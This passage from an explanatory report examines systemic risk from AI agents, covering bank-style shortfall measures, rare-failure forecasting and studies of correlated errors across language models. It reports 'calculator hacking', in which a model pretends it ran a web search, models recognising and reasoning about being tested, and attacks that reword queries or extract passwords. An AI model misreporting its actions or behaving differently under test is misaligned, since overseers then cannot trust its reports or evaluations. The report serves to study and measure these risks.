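where D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and k is the share of its assets that it should hold as capital, which they set at 8%. LRMES is the fraction of share value that the bank would be expected to lose in such a crisis. Consider a bank with €900 billion of debt and shares worth €100 billion. It needs €80 billion of capital, so it has €20 billion to spare. If its shares would lose 40% in the crisis, its SRISK is 72 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.6, a shortfall of about €17 billion. The total for the system adds up the shortfalls and ignores other banks' surpluses, because a healthy bank is unlikely to rescue a failing one in a crisis.

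SRISK has a fairly good record for ranking banks. Brownlees and Engle found that it placed Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the top contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005. Its level in euros or dollars is less certain. A Federal Reserve (2020) research note argues that SRISK is generally too low because of how it defines the capital shortfall. The level also depends on the chosen capital requirement. NYU Stern, which publishes SRISK rankings, uses 8% for most of the world but 5.5% for Europe because accounting standards differ.

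SRISK measures how badly prepared each bank is for a crisis in which the market falls by 10%, but it doesn't estimate how likely that crisis is. Nagaraj and Lee want to treat AI agents the same way.

### Agents that share one model

Nagaraj and Lee begin with a single agent and adapt a formula from banking regulation, in which the expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the fraction lost times the amount at stake. For an agent, expected harm is approximately

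probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of at least one harmful action before a human checks is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before the check. If h is 0.4%, the probability is 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24. Severity is the size of the harm times the fraction that nobody detects and repairs in time. Reach, or blast radius, is the number of accounts, records or euros the action can affect.

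Multiplying three separately estimated averages understates the expected loss if the factors get worse together. An attacker who tricks an agent into harmful actions may also hide the evidence and obtain wider access. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions of 12 steps each, using a factor model like the one above, with ρ = 0.55, to put 3% of sessions under attack. In those sessions, the chance of a harmful financial action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, the recoverable part of the harm fell from 85% to 25%, and reach grew by a factor of 2.5. The product of the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the 1% of sessions with the largest losses.

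They then compared groups of agents by the amount per agent needed to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level.

| Simulated group | Amount per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 |

Sharing a model made the required amount about five times as large. Nagaraj and Lee write that such a group earns essentially no credit for diversification, but this overstates their result, since $782 is only about a third of the figure for a single agent. The group would earn no credit at all only if its agents always failed together. Nagaraj and Lee stress that all the parameters are illustrative, so the factor of five is not an estimate for any real company. A smaller ρ would have produced a smaller gap.

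Their main theorem concerns what remains when the number of agents becomes very large. Each agent's harm has a part of its own, with average μ, and a part due to a shared shock such as a bad update to the model they all use. The shock happens with probability s and adds an average harm of M per agent. As the number of agents grows, their individual parts average out, and the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches

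M·s/(1 − τ) + μ

With M = 1, s = 3%, μ = 0.15 and τ = 95%, this floor is 0.75, compared with an expected harm of 0.18. The shock occurs in 3% of episodes, all of which fall within the worst 5%, so three fifths of those worst episodes include the shock, however many agents there are. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

The theorem assumes a single shock, and it assumes that the agents' individual harms are independent of one another and of that shock. The formula holds when the shock is no more frequent than the tail, here 5%. If half the agents used a second model with its own independent 3% shock, the floor in this example would fall from 0.75 to about 0.66, far less than a halving of the risk.

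For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor and conclude that detection cannot lower it. Only removing the dangerous ability from agents, or exposing fewer of them to the shared shock, would help. This follows almost directly from their assumption that detection always comes after the irreversible act. They acknowledge, in their analysis of a single agent, that the result weakens if reviewers can block some of these actions beforehand. For example, a bank might hold large transfers for human approval.

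Agents that use different models can still share risk. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm by the others, for example by copying their trades. The group's average harm is then 1/(1 − λ) times as large, so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. If λ is constant and there is no shared shock, this higher average still becomes predictable in a large group. But if agents copy each other more under stress, they create a common factor themselves. In one illustration, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of cases with stress, and the expected shortfall is 0.292 against an average of 0.173, even though no two agents share a model. This is one way claim B, about unstable markets, could be true of agents from many developers. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise of λ under stress a conjecture, and experiments on herding among AI agents have not yet tested it.

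### Exposure instead of probability

The floor depends directly on s, the probability of the shared shock, which is the most important parameter and has the least data. If s is 0.3% instead of 3%, the part of the floor due to the shock falls from 0.60 to 0.06. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nobody can calibrate s for groups of agents. A company may have seen one such event in its history, or none. Attackers also change their methods once defenders learn to stop the old ones, so past frequencies are of little use for predicting future ones.

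Their alternative is to define the bad states in advance and measure how exposed the agents are to each of them. For harm that people can reverse, they calculate a mismatch for each agent and each type of harm:

mismatch = (exposure weight × reach) − (control weight × containment)

Reach is the harm the agent could do with all its permissions active, and containment is the harm its controls could prevent or reverse. The mismatch is weighted reach minus weighted containment, and the weights depend on the state. In an illustration with a reach of 1 and a containment of 1.5, the weights are 0.3 and 1.0 under normal conditions, so the mismatch is −1.2 and the controls are sufficient. Under stress, dormant permissions come into use and reviewers can't keep up, so the weights become 2.2 and 0.4. The mismatch rises to +1.6, and the same controls are no longer sufficient for the same agent.

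For the twenty lenders, a regulator could define the bad state as a day on which the shared model misreads income data. If each lender decides 500 loans an hour and needs six hours to notice the fault and switch to manual decisions, the fault affects 60,000 decisions. Both assumptions are quicker to test than an annual probability of 1 in 1,000. Records can confirm the number of loans, and a drill could show within a day that lenders need ten hours, not six.

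Exposure alone is not enough to estimate risk, however. It covers the scenario and the damage in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, but not the probability. A regulator with money for one safeguard would still have to judge whether a faulty update is more likely than a stolen password. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for both probability and severity.

Nagaraj and Lee also rely on probabilities. They take the expected shortfall of the mismatch over a distribution of stress states, which requires knowing how likely the bad states are, and they limit irreversible harm by setting a maximum probability for it. The weights need evidence too, and the comparison with banks is weaker than it looks because AI agents have no long record of how their controls perform under stress. Brownlees and Engle could use a long record of daily prices to estimate how far a bank's shares fall in a crisis.

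Nagaraj and Lee propose checking the exposure calculated from permissions and controls against a statistical prediction of harm from observable factors, such as how many agents share a model. A persistent gap would point to a missing source of risk. They have not done this check, because it requires incident data from real groups of agents. For parameters that nobody can estimate, they recommend using expert judgements or assumed stress values and testing how much the result changes when those values change. In the lenders' case, that would mean reporting the 60,000 affected decisions separately from any guess about how often the fault occurs, so that new evidence on its frequency would not change the exposure figure.

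## Testing one AI system for rare failures

Developers can measure how often one AI system fails more easily than how often a group of systems fails together, because they can run the one system thousands of times before releasing it. But test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the tests can still happen daily.

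### Ordinary sampling

Suppose a system fails on each query with probability p, independently of the other queries. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, so the system could still fail about 300 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

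Now suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. The chance of at least one failure in a million uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

An AI system that fails once in a million uses would fail about 1,000 times a day if it were used a billion times a day. A test with 10,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of producing even one failure.

Measuring a failure rate precisely takes even more tests than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. They needed fewer runs for school maths problems with varying names and numbers, because the failures clustered on a few inputs. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.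 Kim and colleagues therefore tested failure-prone inputs more often and gave each of those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. This technique, importance sampling, achieved the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs. They also used it to distinguish two models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same problem, which had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

All these calculations assume that the test queries are a random sample of the queries the system will receive. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models gave answers of 20,000 tokens or more when prompted with random strings of 40 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A second model determined which tokens were likely to appear in the strings. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced an overlong answer 54.5% of the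 time with one choice of second model, but only 0.93% of the time with another. A failure probability therefore depends on both the system and the source of its inputs. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 1.3% on such strings, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates for ordinary use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that only records passes and failures discards information. One query may never produce a dangerous answer, while another does so once in 500 attempts, yet both will usually pass a single test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that have not yet happened. Their method has five steps:

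1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that an answer shows the bad behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the share S of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through those ten points.
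5. For a deployment with n queries, set S to 1/n. The forecast for the highest score is then ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three families of distributions, and a straight line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel family but do not prove that it applies.

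Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest score is −2.0 and the highest is −1.5, which correspond to a 0.06% and a 1.1% chance of a dangerous answer. If the ten points lie on a line, the highest score rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for 100,000 queries is therefore −0.5, or a 19% chance. A developer who had seen at most a 1.1% chance in testing would have reason to expect that at least one of the 100,000 queries would produce a dangerous answer about a fifth of the times it was asked.

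Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on two of its 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base versions of both. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability.

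The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, which implies that the worst forecasts were off by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

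The single worst query is only part of the danger. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they used 1,000 test queries.

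Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to about 100,000. They expect the method could reach billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and an independent check found large errors over a much smaller range.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times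 too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum say such underestimates can occur because the tail curves upwards instead of following a straight line, or because the test set lacks a rare kind of input. They built an example of the second case, using a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The scores of ordinary prompts do not predict what such an attack will do. The queries in the Anthropic experiments probably resembled one another more than real prompts do, because one model wrote all the queries on a given topic from the same instructions. This may explain why the Anthropic forecasts were less often too low.

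### Measuring the risk of one query

If the bad answer is rare, step 1 of the forecast can require generating thousands of answers to see one. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one specified sentence containing dangerous information. This is quick, but it doesn't count answers that give the same information in other words.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query. They first showed how much checking a single answer misses by putting 313 harmful questions to five open models, without trying to bypass the safeguards, and having an AI grader judge the answers.

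| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one most likely answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers every time. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. If the original gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered version gives it half the time, each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 occurrences in 500 samples give an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model,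 the chance of seeing no harmful answer would be 95%.

On the models in the table, 500 to 1,000 samples gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The comparison can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples would rarely include even one such answer. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one question, which is too small to check by direct sampling.

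Estimates of very small failure probabilities may be unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied a related problem, estimating the chance that a random input makes a model produce a particular token. It compared several estimators on very small models, using known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some estimators often returned zero, and another tended to overestimate. Which one did best depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

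The risk measured for one query is also a poor guide to the risk for similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording.

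They then asked how well such estimates predict the worst risk among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 99.9% of queries have a risk of at most 10%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 new queries has a risk above 10%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst risks in the other 70% fairly accurately. This was an easy test, because most of the queries in the 70% were rewordings of questions that also appeared in the 30%.

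Although they present this step as extreme value theory, they use the observed distribution directly instead of fitting a curve to its tail. Their formula therefore gives a probability of zero for any risk above the highest one in the test set, whereas the line used by Jones and colleagues would still give a forecast there. The two methods would combine well because better estimates for single queries could replace the specified sentences in step 1. The combination would still depend on the new queries resembling the old ones.

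### From the test set to real users

Developers can test how well a forecast transfers to real use by publishing it before release and checking it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did a version of this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these conversations and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

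Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, even for misbehaviour that occurred only a few times in 100,000 answers. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were usually better where a rate changed by at least half.

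These forecasts had the advantage of using recent, real conversations. Most tests use invented or deliberately difficult queries, and their results can differ from those in real use for several other reasons too.

**Updates.** A failure rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. In the OpenAI study, the real rate of hateful content per 100,000 answers was 11.4 with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so its frequency could not have been estimated from earlier records.

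**Changing use.** Rates also changed while the same model was in service. For the typical category, they varied more within one release than between consecutive releases. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

Determined attackers adapt their queries, so the average failure rate over ordinary queries doesn't limit how often they can get a harmful answer. Someone who asks Phi-4 the original question about xenophobia ten times has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer. With the worst rewording, the chance is 88%. Attackers can also share a wording that works, so a query that was rare in testing can become common in use.

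If a model behaves better when it expects a test, the 3/n bound applies only to its behaviour under test, however large n is. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. However, in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, a monitor found the model reasoning explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The simulated conversations reduced this problem, with rates of test recognition fairly close to those in real use.

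Even realistic tests can miss the rarest failures. A catastrophic error that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and someone still has to notice it if it does. With about 700,000 real conversations, the 3/n formula would give an upper bound of roughly 4 in a million on the rate of a failure that never appeared. But Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above about 29 in a million, because they assumed their search might miss anything that occurred fewer than ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

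### Why one system's failure rate is only an input

Suppose careful testing shows that the model shared by the twenty lenders makes a mistake on 1 loan application in 10,000. This average doesn't show how many mistakes will happen on the same day or how much they will cost. Estimating the cost requires loss data and a separate model of the size of losses.

The clustering that Kim and colleagues found in maths problems shows how a low average error rate can hide a joint failure. Suppose all the mistakes come from one unusual way of reporting income, which appears in 1 application in 5,000 and which the model misreads half the time. The average error rate is then 1 in 10,000, as in the tests. If a new tax form leads half of all applicants to report income that way, the error rate rises to 25% at all twenty lenders at once. The model would not have changed, and the original test result would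 still be correct for the old applications.

A regulator would therefore need to know which inputs cause the failures and how many lenders could receive them at once. Buying a different model would protect a lender only if that model handled the new form correctly, and testing the first model can't establish whether it would.

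## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Claim A is that models from different developers are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if their errors were independent. How much protection a lender gets from a second developer's model depends on whether this is true.

The worry behind the claim is known as algorithmic monoculture, and the standard argument for it comes from the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021). Suppose two employers' recruiters each overlook a strong candidate 15% of the time, independently, while a hiring program overlooks one 10% of the time. Each employer gains by switching to the program. But if both switch, a candidate overlooked by one is also overlooked by the other, so the chance that both overlook a strong candidate rises from 2.25% to 10%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and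 Reingold, 2026) restates the argument that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements.

This argument concerns organisations that share one model. Whether it extends to organisations with different models depends on how similar the models' errors are.

### Wrong on the same questions

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The errors of models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39, whereas independent errors would have a correlation of about zero.

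A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, converts such a correlation r into joint errors. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The average error rate in Kohli's panel was about 32%, so two models with independent errors would both be wrong on about 105 of the 1,000 items. A correlation of 0.39 raises this to about 190. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

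Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are just disagreements with the human majority. But Kohli found a similar correlation (0.44 across all pairs of models) when models chose the better of two responses, a task with less disputable answers.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers on exam questions. The average correlation between developers was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Both studies come close to the conditions in claim A and clearly support it.

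Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Pairwise correlations can therefore understate the chance that all the models fail together, as the mathematics of shared failure suggests. However, 17 problems is a small number, and the automatic marking may have rejected some correct answers, because the best model scored only 83.6%, which seems low for the leading models of 2026.

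Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied the stricter test of whether models choose the same wrong answer, using results on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Exam writers usually include a plausible wrong answer, so part of the agreement above this baseline probably comes from the questions. A few pairs are hard to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the times they both erred, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two. A buyer who paid for both models because they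 had different brand names would have got almost no extra protection from the second.

### Programs that fail the same tests

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers working independently make the same mistakes. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs that had passed 200 preliminary checks on a million random inputs each.

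Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault concerned a rule about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

The correlation between failures varied widely around the average. Ron and colleagues could calculate it for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, because both programs in each pair had failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, while in 50 the correlation was zero or negative. A buyer who chose two systems at random might therefore get excellent protection or none.

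Having three programs vote reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average trio would have failed less than once per million inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. After excluding programs that failed three basic tests, the study found that about 66% of the remaining pairs, including pairs written by the same model, shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five programs, the corresponding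 share of the possible improvement was only 24%.

The reported overlap in failures was also greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average overlap score rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge-case tests. Much of this rise may be an artefact, because the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

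### Hard questions, leaked answers and scoring rules

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why hard questions make even unrelated models fail together. In a model by Eckhardt and Lee, the probability that two models both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the questions' difficulties for the two models. Suppose two models each err on 1% of easy questions and 19% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model errs on 10% of questions on average, so if their errors were independent overall, both would err on 1% of questions. Both actually err on 1.8%, even if their errors are independent on each individual question.

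Researchers disagree about how much of the measured correlation comes from difficulty. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within the groups. The shuffled errors had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.39 before shuffling, so difficulty for humans explains little of the original correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) instead inferred each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, and the apparent excess correlation shrank greatly or reversed.

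Neither method settles the dispute, because people and models may find different questions hard, and a difficulty score based on the models' answers can count the errors under investigation as evidence of difficulty. If every model had learned the same false fact from the same website, such a score would rate the question as hard. The dispute doesn't affect claim A, which concerns joint errors whatever their cause.

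Leaked answers can also make models' errors correlate. Suppose two models have seen the answers to half of a 1,000-question test, and each errs independently on 20% of the rest. Both will be wrong on about 20 questions, twice what their overall error rate of 10% would predict. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, since every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities, flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having wrong answers. Removing those questions made little difference.

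That study's results depended much more on scoring. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, but it fell to about 0.65 under methods that limit the influence of extreme values. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had an error correlation of 0.96 when they guessed 34 numbers in statistical models. Both models seem to have estimated how two variables move together overall, when the task was to estimate the relationship with other variables held fixed. Adjusting for this shared misreading lowered the correlation on some datasets.

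The clearest evidence that different models make the same mistakes comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaked answers in the training data don't seem to explain this, because the average correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models answered confidently and correctly.

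But the models' errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0 and is the same for every model. If half the events happen and two forecasters choose numbers independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

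Question format also affects how often every model fails. When Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, every model failed on 10 of them. In a large group of models, at least one usually picks the right option, if only by luck. A lender's model that has to write an explanation or calculate an income has no options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests may understate the risk that every model fails.

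### Whether mixing suppliers helps

Replacing copies of one model with different models gives the largest gain in independence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which AI agents bet on the answers to questions. In separate runs with four small models, the average error correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68, making ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, making ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. Increasing a market from 5 to 40 copies of one model barely changed the equivalent number of independent forecasters. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably raised all these correlations.

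Changing the developer as well as the model adds less.

| Study and task | More closely related models | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, misconceptions | 0.68 (copies of one model) | 0.40 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed exam questions | 0.53 (same family) | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 (same family) | 0.38 |
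| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 (same family) | 0.39 |

Lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to judge claims from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a buyer would learn far more by testing the two models than by checking who made them.

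In Chen's harder test, majority votes among three models scored on average 10 percentage points below the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were of similar quality, a mixed group of three scored about 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best model.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared mistakes than the supplier's name. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers of two models compress together, after adjusting for length and the frequency of individual characters. Texts with similar structure compress better together. They then checked which models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. To estimate how often two models would do this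 by chance, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models, so sharing a wrong answer that attracts models in general did not count as evidence of similarity.

Pairs of models whose text differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once structure was held fixed. The average correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was only −0.22, which explains about 5% of the variation in rank, so structural difference is a weak guide to any single pair. It was more useful for choosing groups. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

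Using different models also can't make up for a gap in their shared training data. If the data omit a rare group of creditworthy borrowers, every model may reject people in that group. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can fix this.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Its measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On the leaderboard with 71 models, their regression implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both err, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate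 than average, the figure is about 74%.

Stronger models' errors may converge partly because of which errors remain. A better model no longer makes careless mistakes, so its few remaining errors fall on questions that are the hardest, have the most convincing wrong answers or have faulty answer keys, where other good models also fail. On software tasks, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so it is too early to treat convergence as a general law.

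Preference training may be another cause. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers so that it learns to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this training. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version almost nine times as large. These were copies of one model, so the result doesn't show that preference training makes different developers' models more alike.

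Joint errors can become rarer even if the correlation between models' errors rises, as long as each model becomes accurate enough. Two models that each err on 20% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 8.8% of them. If their error rates fall to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. But the second model is then right on only 38% of the questions the first gets wrong, down from 56%. A bank that uses the second model to check the first would make fewer bad decisions, though the check would catch a smaller share of the first model's errors.

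### From shared errors to shared losses

An error that two models share on a benchmark does no harm there, but it becomes systemic if many organisations rely on those models, meet the same kind of case at about the same time and act on the error before anyone notices. If a correlation of 0.4 carried over to the twenty lenders' daily failures, the lenders would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. It may not carry over, because the studies measured correlation across questions, and a lender's daily failures also depend on which applications arrive and how its staff handle them.

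Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. This shows how similar rankings can shut someone out of a whole market, but it doesn't show that the exclusions were mistakes, since 20 firms with the same perfect ranking would exclude 75% of applicants.

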